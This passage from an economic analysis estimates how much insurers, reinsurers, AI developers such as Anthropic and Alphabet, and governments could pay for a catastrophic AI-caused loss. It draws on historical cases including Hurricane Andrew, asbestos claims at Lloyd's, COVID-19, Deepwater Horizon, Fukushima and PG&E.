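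| Return period | Chance in any year | Insured loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 309 |
| 100 years | 1% | 477 |
| 250 years | 0.4% | 606 |

Verisk puts the chance of a year with $309 billion in losses at 5 percent, while Swiss Re puts the chance of a slightly larger loss at 10 percent. These are two of the best-informed organizations in the industry, and their estimates differ by a factor of two for an event that should happen several times in a lifetime. They probably differ by more for rarer events.

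The models also change quickly. In its 2021 report, Verisk estimated an average annual loss of $87 billion, about half the current figure, and a 250-year loss of $359 billion. Part of the increase is real, since people have built more property in dangerous places and construction costs have risen. The rest comes from better data, new models and changes in method, so the earlier reports probably understated the risk. Actual losses over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation and growth in property, averaged $134 billion a year, which is below the current estimate. Ten years are too few to tell whether the estimate is too high or the decade was lucky.

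Insurers rely on catastrophes in different regions being independent. Verisk's 250-year loss is $565 billion for North America, $128 billion for Europe, $100 billion for Latin America, $79 billion for Asia and $46 billion for Oceania. These add up to $918 billion, but the 250-year loss for the whole world is only $606 billion, because the regions rarely have their worst years together. Insurers would lose this benefit if one AI defect caused losses on every continent in the same week.

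### Who paid

Victims have paid for most of the damage. Insurers covered 49 percent of worldwide losses from natural catastrophes in 2025, the highest share in Swiss Re's records, mainly because so much of the damage was in the United States. The share is much lower in poor countries. An earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 did about $12 billion of damage, and insurers there paid less than $100 million, according to Verisk. Even in Japan, a rich country, insurers covered only about a fifth of the damage from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

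Reinsurers have paid a small and shrinking share of insured losses. The next table shows figures, in billions of dollars, from Guy Carpenter's *Reinsurers’ lower share of catastrophe losses* (2026). The totals differ from Swiss Re's. They include claims on the US government's flood insurance program but exclude losses from COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.

| Year | All insured losses | Paid by reinsurers | Reinsurers' share |
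|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 130 | 27 | 21% |
| 2018 | 91 | 17 | 18% |
| 2019 | 67 | 16 | 24% |
| 2020 | 89 | 13 | 15% |
| 2021 | 115 | 24 | 21% |
| 2022 | 129 | 24 | 18% |
| 2023 | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| 2024 | 147 | 16 | 11% |
| 2025 | 109 | 14 | 13% |

Guy Carpenter's *Reinsurance buyers experience market softening as reinsurers grow capital following strong returns* (2025) had earlier estimated the 2025 share at 11 percent, compared with 20 percent before 2023. The revised estimate shows the same pattern. Reinsurers paid about 40 percent less in 2024 than in 2017, even though insured losses were higher and reinsurers had over $100 billion more capital.

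A reinsurer usually pays only the part of a loss above a set threshold, called the attachment point. Reinsurers raised their attachment points in 2023, so frequent medium-sized losses have since stayed mostly with primary insurers. For example, if an insurer has cover for losses above $100 million per storm and loses $150 million in each of three storms, the reinsurer pays $150 million in total. If the attachment point rises to $200 million, the reinsurer pays nothing. Estimating how much a reinsurer will pay therefore requires knowing its contracts as well as its capital.

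Reinsurers pay a larger share of very large losses than of smaller ones. Twenty large reinsurers that S&P Global Ratings follows bore 13.5 percent of all insured catastrophe losses in 2025 but about 22 percent of those from the California fires. In peak years, reinsurers cover more than half of the losses above the trend, according to Swiss Re's *sigma 1/2025* (2025). Losses of $320 billion in a year would be $172 billion above the current trend, so at that rate reinsurers would owe more than $86 billion on the excess alone. An $86 billion bill would be just over a tenth of Aon's $800 billion figure for their capital.

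S&P believes that reinsurers could withstand an industry loss of more than $300 billion and still meet its strictest capital standard. But they would pay only part of that loss. S&P expects the twenty reinsurers in its analysis to bear 20 percent of industry losses over the long term, or about $60 billion of a $300 billion loss. It also estimates that they could lose $73 billion in a severe scenario before their capital started to shrink, if investments perform as expected. They could absorb less if the catastrophe also caused a stock market crash.

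### Hurricane Andrew

Some insurers can fail even when the industry as a whole has plenty of capital. Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992. The costliest hurricane until then, Hugo in 1989, had cost insurers about $4 billion. Within hours of landfall, AIR, a small modeling company now part of Verisk, warned insurers that Andrew might cost more than $13 billion. Many underwriters found this hard to believe, but the final bill was about $16 billion.

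That was a tenth of American insurers' surplus, but the losses fell heavily on companies with many customers in south Florida. They had set their prices using claims from a few quiet decades, which were a poor guide to losses from a storm this strong. About eleven insurers failed, though counts range from eight to sixteen depending on the period. Allstate, one of the largest American insurers, paid out more than it had earned from over 50 years of business in Florida. State Farm's property insurance subsidiary survived with money from its parent company.

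Customers of the failed insurers turned to Florida's guaranty fund, which pays such claims up to a limit and recovers the money through a levy on the surviving insurers. The levy could not raise enough in one year, so the fund borrowed nearly half a billion dollars through bonds that the city of Homestead issued, and repaid them with further levies. Insurers could pass the levies on in their prices, so other Floridians paid some of the failed companies' claims.

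The surviving insurers then tried to leave Florida. The state restricted how many policies they could cancel, created an insurer of last resort for people who could find no other cover, and set up a fund to reinsure hurricane losses. Meanwhile, higher prices attracted investors, who put more than $4 billion into new reinsurance companies in Bermuda within about a year. New capital came more quickly than in 2022. The investors had good reason to think they understood the risk, because hurricanes were familiar and they could use the new models to price it.

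### Asbestos at Lloyd's

Hurricane Andrew destroyed houses in a single night and insurers knew the approximate cost within months, but asbestos claims took decades to emerge. Manufacturers used asbestos in insulation, shipbuilding and brake linings for much of the twentieth century. Workers who inhaled its fibers developed lung disease and cancer, often 20 to 50 years later. From 1973 onward, American courts made it much easier to sue the manufacturers, who then claimed on their liability insurance.

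Most of the insurers' old policies covered any injury that happened while the policy was in force, however late the victim claimed. Some American courts decided in the early 1980s that an asbestos injury continues from the first exposure until the disease appears. A claim by a worker who inhaled fibers in 1950 and fell ill in 1980 could therefore fall under policies from all 30 years. Insurers owed money under contracts they had priced decades earlier without considering asbestos.

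Much of this business had reached Lloyd's of London, either directly or as reinsurance. Lloyd's is a market in which groups called syndicates sell insurance. Until 1994 the capital came entirely from wealthy individuals, known as Names, who accepted unlimited liability for their share of the losses. Each syndicate legally lasted one year, and normally closed its accounts after three years by paying a later syndicate to take over any remaining claims. Someone who became a Name in 1985 could therefore be liable for a share of the claims on policies sold in the 1940s. If the earlier syndicate had paid too little, the later syndicate's Names had to cover the difference.

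Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on business from 1988 to 1992. Asbestos and pollution claims caused part of the loss. A run of disasters, including the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, also hit syndicates that had reinsured one another. These syndicates passed the same loss around the market several times, and some discovered that they had indirectly reinsured themselves.

The Names had unlimited liability, so Lloyd's could in principle claim everything they owned, but many could not pay, and thousands refused and sued, some alleging that insiders had recruited them to share losses already on the way. In 1996 Lloyd's settled with most of them, at a cost of about £3.2 billion, and moved all its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas. Nobody yet knew whether Equitas had enough money. That doubt largely ended in 2007, when Berkshire Hathaway's National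 Indemnity took over its claims and promised up to $7 billion beyond the existing reserves.

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. Claimants received less than half of that after legal costs. AM Best later estimated that American insurers would eventually lose about $100 billion. Asbestos is therefore, like Hurricane Katrina, one of the costliest insured losses, although Swiss Re's rankings don't include it.

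The long delay made this sum easier to pay, because insurers could use several decades of profits and investment income. The delay also meant that some of those who owed the money had gone bankrupt by the time claimants needed it. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust that took over its liabilities has paid claimants between 5 and 10 percent of the value of their claims since 1995. If an AI product caused harm that took years to notice, claims could build up in a similar way under its developer's old insurance policies.

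### COVID-19

The pandemic came closer than any other recent event to causing losses in every country at once. In May 2020 Lloyd's forecast that it would cost non-life insurers $107 billion in claims that year, about as much as Katrina, plus $96 billion in investment losses. The markets recovered, and by the end of 2021 non-life insurers and reinsurers had reported roughly $40 billion in claims, much of it for canceled events and closed businesses.

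Exclusions explain much of the gap between the damage and what insurers paid. Business interruption insurance replaces lost income when a company has to close, but usually only after physical damage such as a fire. American insurers also began to exclude viruses by name after the SARS outbreak of 2003. In 2020 American insurance regulators found that 83 percent of business interruption policies excluded viruses and 98 percent required physical loss. Most policyholders who sued in the United States lost.

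An American insurers' association estimated that pandemic closures were costing businesses with fewer than 100 employees $255–431 billion a month. The association had an interest in a high figure because it was arguing against proposals to make insurers pay regardless of their contracts. At that rate, paying for these losses would have used up the industry's surplus of about $800 billion in two to three months. Insurers stayed solvent largely because their contracts didn't cover most of the pandemic's cost, which ran to trillions of dollars.

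British insurers were less successful at avoiding the claims. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that many policies with wording about infectious disease or government closures covered losses from the pandemic. The decision affected as many as 370,000 policyholders. Insurers had not intended to sell these businesses pandemic cover, but the wording was broad enough to include it. The silent cover for AI could likewise leave insurers paying for losses they did not intend to cover.

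Life insurers seldom exclude pandemics. In the United States they paid $78 billion in death benefits in 2019, $90 billion in 2020 and $100 billion in 2021. Over 2020 and 2021 they paid $34 billion more than they would have at the 2019 rate, though COVID-19 did not cause all of the increase. They would have paid more if the disease had mainly killed working-age adults, who have more life insurance than the elderly.

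### How far the record goes

The largest losses insurers have paid show the minimum the industry can pay. In 2025 prices, insurers paid about $108 billion for Hurricane Katrina and about $190 billion for all of 2017, and the industry as a whole remained in business. Insurers have more capital today, so they could probably pay more. A $1 trillion harm would be about nine times Katrina's insured loss and about five times the 2017 total.

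Nobody knows how much more than that insurers could pay. They have never faced a sudden, worldwide loss that their contracts clearly covered while their own investments were losing value. Katrina, September 11 and the Los Angeles fires each struck one country, while insurers elsewhere kept collecting premiums and most of their investments kept their value. Asbestos claims had one underlying cause, but they arrived over half a century. COVID-19 struck everywhere within weeks, but insurers owed only a small part of the damage.

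## Company value and the market capitalization of AI firms

A company that causes a disaster owes whatever its insurers don't pay. For an AI developer, that could be most of the loss, since nobody seems to have assembled more than about $20 billion of insurance for one company. Some developers look rich enough to pay far more than that themselves, but how much more depends on whether their wealth is measured by cash and securities or by market value. Alphabet, which owns Google, had $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025. In August 2026, investors valued the whole company at $4.55 trillion, about 36 times as much.

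### Four measures of what a company could pay

Cash is the easiest asset for a company to pay out. Companies usually count it together with government bonds and other securities that they could sell within days. But a company with a large cash balance may have even larger debts, and most companies need some of their cash for wages and suppliers.

Book equity, the capital recorded in a company's accounts, comes closest to measuring how much loss the company can absorb, but it can be too low or too high. Accountants mostly leave out software, brands and know-how that a company has developed itself, which can make equity too low. It can be too high because they record a data center at its cost minus an allowance for wear, and a forced sale might bring in much less.

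A company can pay for a loss out of several years' profit, and it can borrow against future profit to raise money sooner. If it earns $50 billion a year and lenders will lend it twice that, it can raise $100 billion at once. In 2013 Verizon, an American telephone company, sold $49 billion of bonds in a single day to help pay for a takeover that its lenders expected to increase its profit. Borrowing to pay damages doesn't add profit, so lenders would probably lend a company less for that purpose and charge it more interest.

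Market capitalization is the share price times the number of shares. It reflects everything investors expect shareholders to receive, including profits decades away. Nvidia, which designs chips for AI, was worth about 27 times its latest yearly profit in late November 2026, even after a steep fall in its share price.

These measures overlap, so adding them would count the same money more than once. Cash is one of the assets counted in calculating book equity, and the share price already reflects cash, debts and expected future profits.

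### Limited liability

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. When the company harms someone, the victim has a claim on the company's assets, and the shareholders can lose only what they invested. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt after an accident, the victims could not claim Amazon's or Google's assets just because those companies own shares. They would have to show that Amazon or Google had itself done something wrong.

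Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, for example when the owners have treated the company's money as their own. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil. It is rare and happens almost entirely to small companies with a few owners.

The law could instead make shareholders liable for a proportional part of a company's debts, as California did until 1931. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a similar rule for damages owed to people a company injures. The owner of 1 percent of the shares would owe 1 percent of any unpaid damages. This would give victims a claim on far more wealth. But collecting it from millions of shareholders in many countries would be slow, given that Lloyd's of London had trouble collecting from a few thousand Names.

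Under the present rule, market capitalization measures wealth that belongs to the shareholders. Victims can obtain that wealth only indirectly, if the company gives them new shares or the proceeds from selling new shares.

### How many shares Anthropic has

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and reports of its value differ because its share structure is unusual. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed 7.58 billion shares, a price of $96 and a market value of $1.27 trillion. But 7.58 billion shares at $96 would be worth $728 billion.

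The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes five classes of shares. Class A and Class N have the same financial rights, but Class N, held mostly by business partners, has no vote. Classes E, F and T give employees, founders and a trust certain voting powers but no share of the profits. Market capitalization should therefore count only Class A and Class N shares. Google's count of 7.58 billion shares probably covers only one of these two classes, while its market value figure implies about 13.2 billion shares.

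Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the banks managing the sale had bought an extra 147 million shares under an option, which brings the total to about 13.37 billion shares. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so the company was worth about $1.3 trillion. Trading had opened at $111.50, which would value the company at $1.49 trillion and explains why some headlines called Anthropic a $1.5 trillion company.

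Reports also differ on how much money Anthropic raised. Stan's figure of $81 billion leaves out the banks' extra shares and a separate sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic got about $117.6 billion before fees, counting both and excluding what existing shareholders received for their own shares. It already had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it should now have roughly $249 billion.

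### Eight companies compared

All figures in the table are in billions of dollars. Most of the yearly profits and several of the market values come from *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026), and OpenAI's valuation comes from Fortune (2026). Cash and equity for the first five companies come from their accounts for December 2025 or January 2026.

| Company | Cash and securities | Book equity | Latest yearly profit | Market value | Date of market value |
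|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63 | 157 | 120 | 3,300 | November 2026 |
| Alphabet | 127 | 415 | 132 | 4,550 | August 2026 |
| Microsoft | 89 | 391 | 134 | 3,700 | August 2026 |
| Amazon | 123 | 411 | 78 | over 2,000 | August 2026 |
| Meta | 82 | 217 | 60 | 1,700 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 249 | about 250 | −1.3 (operating, nine months) | 1,300 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | not public | not public | loss | 852 | last valuation as of June 2026 |
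| SpaceX | about 25 | about 41 | about −5 | 1,770 | June 2026 |

The cash and equity figures for SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, date from before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. That sale added tens of billions to both. The August market values are probably too high now, because American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows by November 19. OpenAI is still private, so its value here is the one investors agreed on in its last funding round.

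Anthropic's equity should be close to its cash, though this is an estimate. Before the public sale, the company had raised $141 billion and spent only about $10 billion of it. Investors provided most of the money raised in exchange for shares or notes that convert into shares.

Anthropic's official accounts show a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that most of the $80 billion lost in the first half came from notes that promised their holders shares in the company. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of those shares, and accountants recorded the increase as a loss, although no money left the company. Its operating loss for the nine months, which excludes this effect, was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33 billion, according to figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

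The seven companies other than OpenAI together have roughly $760 billion in cash, $1.9 trillion in equity and $18 trillion in market value. Market value therefore overstates what they could pay in damages by a factor of about ten, judged by the equity in their accounts.

Even the $1.9 trillion includes some double counting, because these companies own parts of one another. Amazon reported a profit of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and its pre-tax income included $53.4 billion, mainly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in November. An accident that ruined Anthropic would reduce the capital of several companies that might otherwise rescue it.

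### Why market value is not a fund

Nvidia's market value fell from about $5.7 trillion on October 2, 2026, to about $3.3 trillion on November 20. That drop of $2.4 trillion is three times the capital of all the world's reinsurers. It happened because investors had become more worried about the prospects for AI and would pay less for a share of Nvidia's future profits. Nvidia had not caused an accident and did not owe anyone damages.

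Nobody received the $2.4 trillion. A share price comes from the small fraction of shares traded on a given day, and market capitalization multiplies that price by all the shares, which assumes the rest are worth the same. When the price drops, every shareholder becomes poorer on paper, but Nvidia still has the same contracted factories, engineers and cash.

A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares. Anthropic has just done this on a larger scale than any company before it. It sold about 1.4 billion new shares, or 10.6 percent of the total, and raised $117.6 billion, which was 9 percent of its market value at the end of the first day of trading. It had months to prepare, nearly two dozen banks to help, and investors who expected it to grow, and it would have none of these after a catastrophe.

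A liability can shrink the company value that is meant to pay for it. Suppose a company has $50 billion in cash and no debts, and investors expect it to earn $20 billion a year forever. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, those profits are worth $20 billion ÷ 0.10 = $200 billion today. Adding the cash gives a market value of $250 billion.

The company then causes an accident and owes $100 billion. If nothing else changed, it would still be worth $150 billion and could easily sell enough new shares to pay. But some customers leave and regulators restrict its products, so investors now expect profits of only $10 billion a year. They also consider the company riskier and want a return of 12.5 percent, which makes the future profits worth $80 billion. Together with its cash, the company has $130 billion. After subtracting the $100 billion debt, its market value is $30 billion, which is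 $220 billion less than before the accident.

This company can still pay the $100 billion it owes by handing over its $50 billion in cash and raising the other $50 billion from new investors, who receive 62.5 percent of a business worth $80 billion. If expected profits fall to $5 billion a year instead, the business is worth only $40 billion. No sensible investor would put in more than that, so the victims get at most $90 billion of the $100 billion they are owed, even though the company had a market value of $250 billion.

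More generally, if a company has net cash of A and future profits worth V, and an accident destroys a fraction f of those profits, the most it can pay is

A + (1 − f)V.

In the last case f is 0.8, and the formula gives 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 90. The true gap is slightly above zero. Measuring the harm against market value instead gives a gap of −0.4 orders of magnitude, which would wrongly suggest that there is plenty of money.

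Anthropic's market value of $1.3 trillion consists of about $249 billion in cash and about $1,050 billion in expected future profits. By Gerut's figures, an average large technology company on the Nasdaq trades at 34 times its past year's profit or 25 times its next year's. At those rates, Anthropic would have to earn $38–52 billion a year to justify its market value, and it doesn't yet make an operating profit. If an accident destroyed 80 percent of its expected profits, its capacity to pay for losses would be about $460 billion by the formula, and if the accident destroyed all of them, only the $249 billion in cash would remain.

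Victims might not get all of that cash. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo. It expects to pay for these out of revenue over many years, so most of the total does not yet count as debt. But if Anthropic stopped paying, its suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts, minus what they earned by renting the computers to someone else.

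Suppose the suppliers' claims came to $300 billion, about a third of the commitments, and accident victims were owed another $300 billion. If all the claims ranked equally and Anthropic had only its $249 billion, each claimant would receive just over 41 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get about $125 billion in total. The size of the suppliers' claims is hard to guess because it would depend on whether other AI companies still wanted the computers, and they might not if the accident had frightened their customers too.

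### Four companies that faced huge claims

Several companies have faced claims that were large compared with their capital. The next table covers four well-known cases, using approximate figures.

| Company and event | Total cost | Time to pay | Equity beforehand | Who else paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $65 billion | over 20 years | $102 billion | Partners and taxpayers |
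| TEPCO, Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | ¥23.4 trillion | several decades | ¥2.5 trillion | The state, other utilities and electricity customers |
| PG&E, California wildfires, 2015–18 | $25.5 billion | settlement after a 17-month bankruptcy | $19 billion | New investors, lenders and the victims |
| Tobacco companies, settlement with 46 states, 1998 | at least $206 billion | first 25 years, then indefinitely | $16 billion at Philip Morris, the largest | Smokers |

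BP is the only one of the four whose equity exceeded the bill. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in April 2010, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. By late June its market value had fallen from about $190 billion to about $85 billion. Shareholders had lost more than the spill would eventually cost before most of the claims had reached a court.

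Even so, BP could not have paid $65 billion at once. Under pressure from the White House, it promised $20 billion to a compensation fund, in installments over three and a half years. It canceled three dividends and sold oil fields and other assets for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 it agreed to pay the federal government and five states another $20.8 billion, with some payments spread over 18 years. Its business partners contributed about $5 billion. BP could deduct much of the cost from its taxable profits. In 2016 it estimated the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax, so governments bore most of the difference.

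BP's other wells kept producing throughout, and it earned nearly $26 billion in 2011. The tobacco companies depended even more on continuing profits. Their annual payments to the states rise and fall with the number of cigarettes they sell, and they raised prices by 45 cents a pack within days of signing the settlement. Philip Morris owed about half of the total, which was about six times its equity of $16 billion (a gap of 0.8 orders of magnitude). It could still pay because its customers were addicted and the states let it keep selling.

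The tobacco settlement was also worth less than it looks because the payments were spread over many years. At 8 percent annual interest, $206 billion paid in 25 equal annual installments would have been worth about $88 billion in 1998.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had no comparable way to pay for three reactor meltdowns. Japanese law makes a nuclear plant's operator liable without limit, but it required TEPCO to arrange only ¥120 billion in financial security for the plant. The total cost, including cleaning up the land and dismantling the reactors, is more than nine times TEPCO's equity a year before the accident. About ¥9 trillion of that cost is compensation to victims.

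To keep TEPCO in business, the government set up a fund in 2011 to advance the compensation money, and a year later it paid ¥1 trillion for a majority of the voting rights in the company. TEPCO and other nuclear operators are repaying the fund over decades, partly by charging their customers more. The victims have received much more than TEPCO could have paid them, because the government had far greater resources and supported the company. Without that support, TEPCO's unlimited legal liability would have been of little use to them.

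Victims in California had no such backing. PG&E, the main electricity company in the north of the state, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of fires. The worst, the Camp Fire, killed 85 people. PG&E's market value had fallen from about $36 billion before the October 2017 fires to less than $5 billion. It later settled for $11 billion with insurers, $1 billion with local governments and $13.5 billion with individual victims.

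Half of the victims' $13.5 billion was in PG&E shares. When the company left bankruptcy in July 2020, the shares were worth about $4.3 billion instead of the intended $6.75 billion. The price later recovered, but the victims depended for years on the success of the company that had burned down their homes, and another large fire could have made their shares worthless. By 2024 the trust that held the money had paid them about 70 percent of their approved claims.

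An AI developer would probably find it harder than these companies to keep its customers. People in northern California can't easily switch to another electricity grid, but *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly while its own commitments continue. However, those customers may be unable to move to a competitor. Evan Schlossman, whose investment fund owns a stake in OpenAI, told Gerut that no AI company has enough computing power to serve everyone if all customers moved to it at once. This shortage would help a developer whose accident seemed to be its own fault alone, but it would not protect the developer's profits if people blamed AI in general or a government ordered the developer to shut down its models.

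### Could AI developers pay $20 billion?

In 2025 Trout examined whether the leading AI developers would be judgment-proof against a liability of $20 billion. Trout chose that figure, which is also the ceiling on insurance cover, to avoid guessing how large a disaster might be.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions and a market value in the trillions, and Trout considered any one of these facts "more or less dispositive". Net assets and revenue are better evidence than market value, for the reasons above.

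Trout thought most of the younger companies would fail. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. Its assets, like those of smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, were mostly algorithms, reputation and skilled employees. Creditors can't easily sell any of these, and California law lets the employees leave for a competitor. Anthropic might have survived by raising more money if its investors had stayed confident.

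OpenAI was a less certain case. Investors had valued it at $300 billion, but it had lost about $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought the company might raise the money, or its investors might rush to sell and push it into bankruptcy.

Trout judged xAI much more likely to pay, partly because it controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 Nvidia chips. If xAI owned the chips, it had an asset worth about $4 billion. The other reason was that Elon Musk, with a fortune of about $374 billion, backed the company. But limited liability means victims of xAI would have had no claim on that fortune. Musk might well have chosen to rescue the company to protect his investment, but a voluntary rescue is less reliable than an asset the company owns.

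All the large developers would probably pass the same test today. Anthropic has changed most, since its cash is now more than 12 times the liability. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose equity was about twice the liability even before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but in March 2026 it announced a $122 billion funding round, some of it conditional. Smaller developers could still fail the test, and their models may also be capable of serious harm.

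These companies have grown so much that $20 billion is no longer a demanding test. The next table shows how many orders of magnitude separate three sizes of liability from the book equity of four companies.

| Company | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SpaceX (before its share sale) | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

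Whether each company could pay for a $200 billion loss depends on how much of its equity would survive the accident. Alphabet could probably pay if it had a few years to do so, as BP did, because it also makes $132 billion a year in profit. Anthropic nominally has enough cash, but paying would leave it with less than $50 billion in cash and $895 billion in commitments. None of the eight companies has enough equity to cover a $1 trillion loss. Alphabet comes closest, but it would also need about four years of profit at the current rate, uninterrupted by the accident.

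### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first describe the risks of buying them. Anthropic described these risks in about 94 pages of its filing. It warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan). Insurers might also lack the necessary expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its current insurance may not be sufficient.

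Shareholders can sue a company over a risk missing from such a filing, so companies have a reason to include every risk they can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But the statement about insurers is easy to believe, because reinsurers together could probably pay only $125–500 billion for one event. Anthropic's own cash is now within that range.

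The filing also describes much smaller events that could draw on that cash. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to compensate some business partners or customers for certain losses without limit. Anthropic has also warned that missing one payment could put it in default on other agreements, letting lenders demand early repayment and suppliers cut off its computers. A company in that position could lose its revenue while still disputing how much it owed victims.

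In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, so it paid part of it from its own money. The settlement did not threaten its survival, because it had raised $13 billion from investors in the same month.

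## How much a government can pay

A government can pay when companies and insurers cannot, mainly because it can tax a whole economy. Victims of the Fukushima accident received trillions of yen that TEPCO did not have, because the Japanese state advanced the money. American federal, state and local governments will together collect nearly $10 trillion in 2026, or about 30 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Their revenue will be about five times the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers and all the world's reinsurers.

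Almost all of that money already has a use, however. American governments will spend about 38 percent of GDP this year. To pay for a large new loss, a government must raise taxes, borrow or create money. This is true even if it promised in advance to pay, as some governments have for terrorism or nuclear accidents.

### Taxes, borrowing and new money

Taxes are the slowest of the three. A legislature has to agree on them, and they give people a reason to work less, move abroad or hide their income, so beyond some tax rate, revenue falls. The economists Mathias Trabandt and Harald Uhlig estimated in 2011 that the United States could collect about 30 percent more by taxing labor more heavily, while 14 European countries, whose taxes were already higher, could collect only 8 percent more. For the United States today, 30 percent more would be almost $3 trillion a year.

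Borrowing is much faster. A government can sell bonds within days and repay them over decades, but lenders ask for a higher interest rate if they fear default or inflation. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to any disaster. The average yield on ten-year government bonds in the Group of Seven, the largest rich economies, rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, attribute the rise to high public debt, an oil price shock, persistent inflation, strong investment and the growth that investors expect from AI.

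A government with its own currency can also have its central bank create money to buy government bonds. The new money can put builders and factories back to work if a disaster has left them idle, but it mostly pushes up prices if they are already busy. Members of the euro area cannot do this on their own, and neither can a country that owes its debts in dollars it doesn't issue.

Inflation makes bondholders pay part of the bill. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP and prices unexpectedly rise by 10 percent. The debt is the same in dollars, but GDP in dollars is 10 percent larger, so the debt falls to 91 percent of GDP. Bondholders have lost the equivalent of 9 percent of GDP, much as if they had paid a tax. Inflation helps less when debt falls due soon, because lenders then demand a higher rate to renew it. In the Group of Seven and Spain, nearly 30 percent of government debt now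 matures within a year, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026).

### The debt equation

Economists measure government debt as a share of GDP, because GDP is what a government can tax. Let d be that share, r the average interest rate on the debt and g the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. Let s be the primary surplus, which is revenue minus all spending except interest, also as a share of GDP. The yearly change in the debt ratio is then approximately

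Δd = (r − g)d − s.

Interest makes the debt grow at the rate r, while GDP grows at the rate g. If the two rates are equal and the primary budget balances, the ratio stays where it is, even though the government never repays anything. (The exact version divides the first term by 1 + g, which matters little at ordinary growth rates.)

Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and debts of 100. The interest rate and the growth rate are both 4 percent. The government collects 30 in revenue and spends 30, apart from interest. A disaster then costs it 20 percent of GDP, and it borrows the whole amount. The table shows three possible outcomes.

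| What else happens | Debt, % of GDP | r − g, percentage points | Primary surplus needed to hold the ratio steady, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest rises to 5% | 120 | 1 | 1.2 |
| GDP falls by a tenth, interest rises to 6% and growth slows to 3% | 133 | 3 | 4.0 |

In the first case, the government never has to raise taxes to pay for the disaster. In the third, it faces a worse problem than the table shows. If revenue falls in line with GDP, the government collects only 27 and still spends 30, a primary deficit of 3.3 percent of the smaller GDP. To reach the surplus of 4 percent, it would have to raise taxes or cut spending by 7.3 percent of GDP in total, about a quarter of its revenue. The direct cost is 20 in all three cases, so the disaster's effects on growth and interest rates matter more than the size of that cost.

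### What governments collect and owe

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in difficulty and publishes a regular survey of public finances, the *Fiscal Monitor*. The next table shows the April edition's forecasts for 2026. All rows except the first are percentages of GDP. The dollar figures are approximate, and the world's revenue and spending are estimated from the averages for richer and poorer countries.

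| | United States | Euro area | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, $ trillion | 32 | 19 | 21 | 120 |
| Revenue | 30.4 | 46.9 | 24.7 | about 32 |
| Spending | 37.9 | 50.2 | 32.8 | about 37 |
| Deficit | 7.5 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Gross debt | 125.8 | 87.8 | 106.9 | 95.3 |
| Interest cost | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | nearly 3 |

The interest costs for the three economies are net of the interest their governments receive, while the world figure is gross. China's fiscal position is probably worse than the table suggests. The IMF notes that these figures cover a narrower part of the Chinese government than the estimates in its China reports, and they leave out much of the infrastructure that local governments finance outside their budgets.

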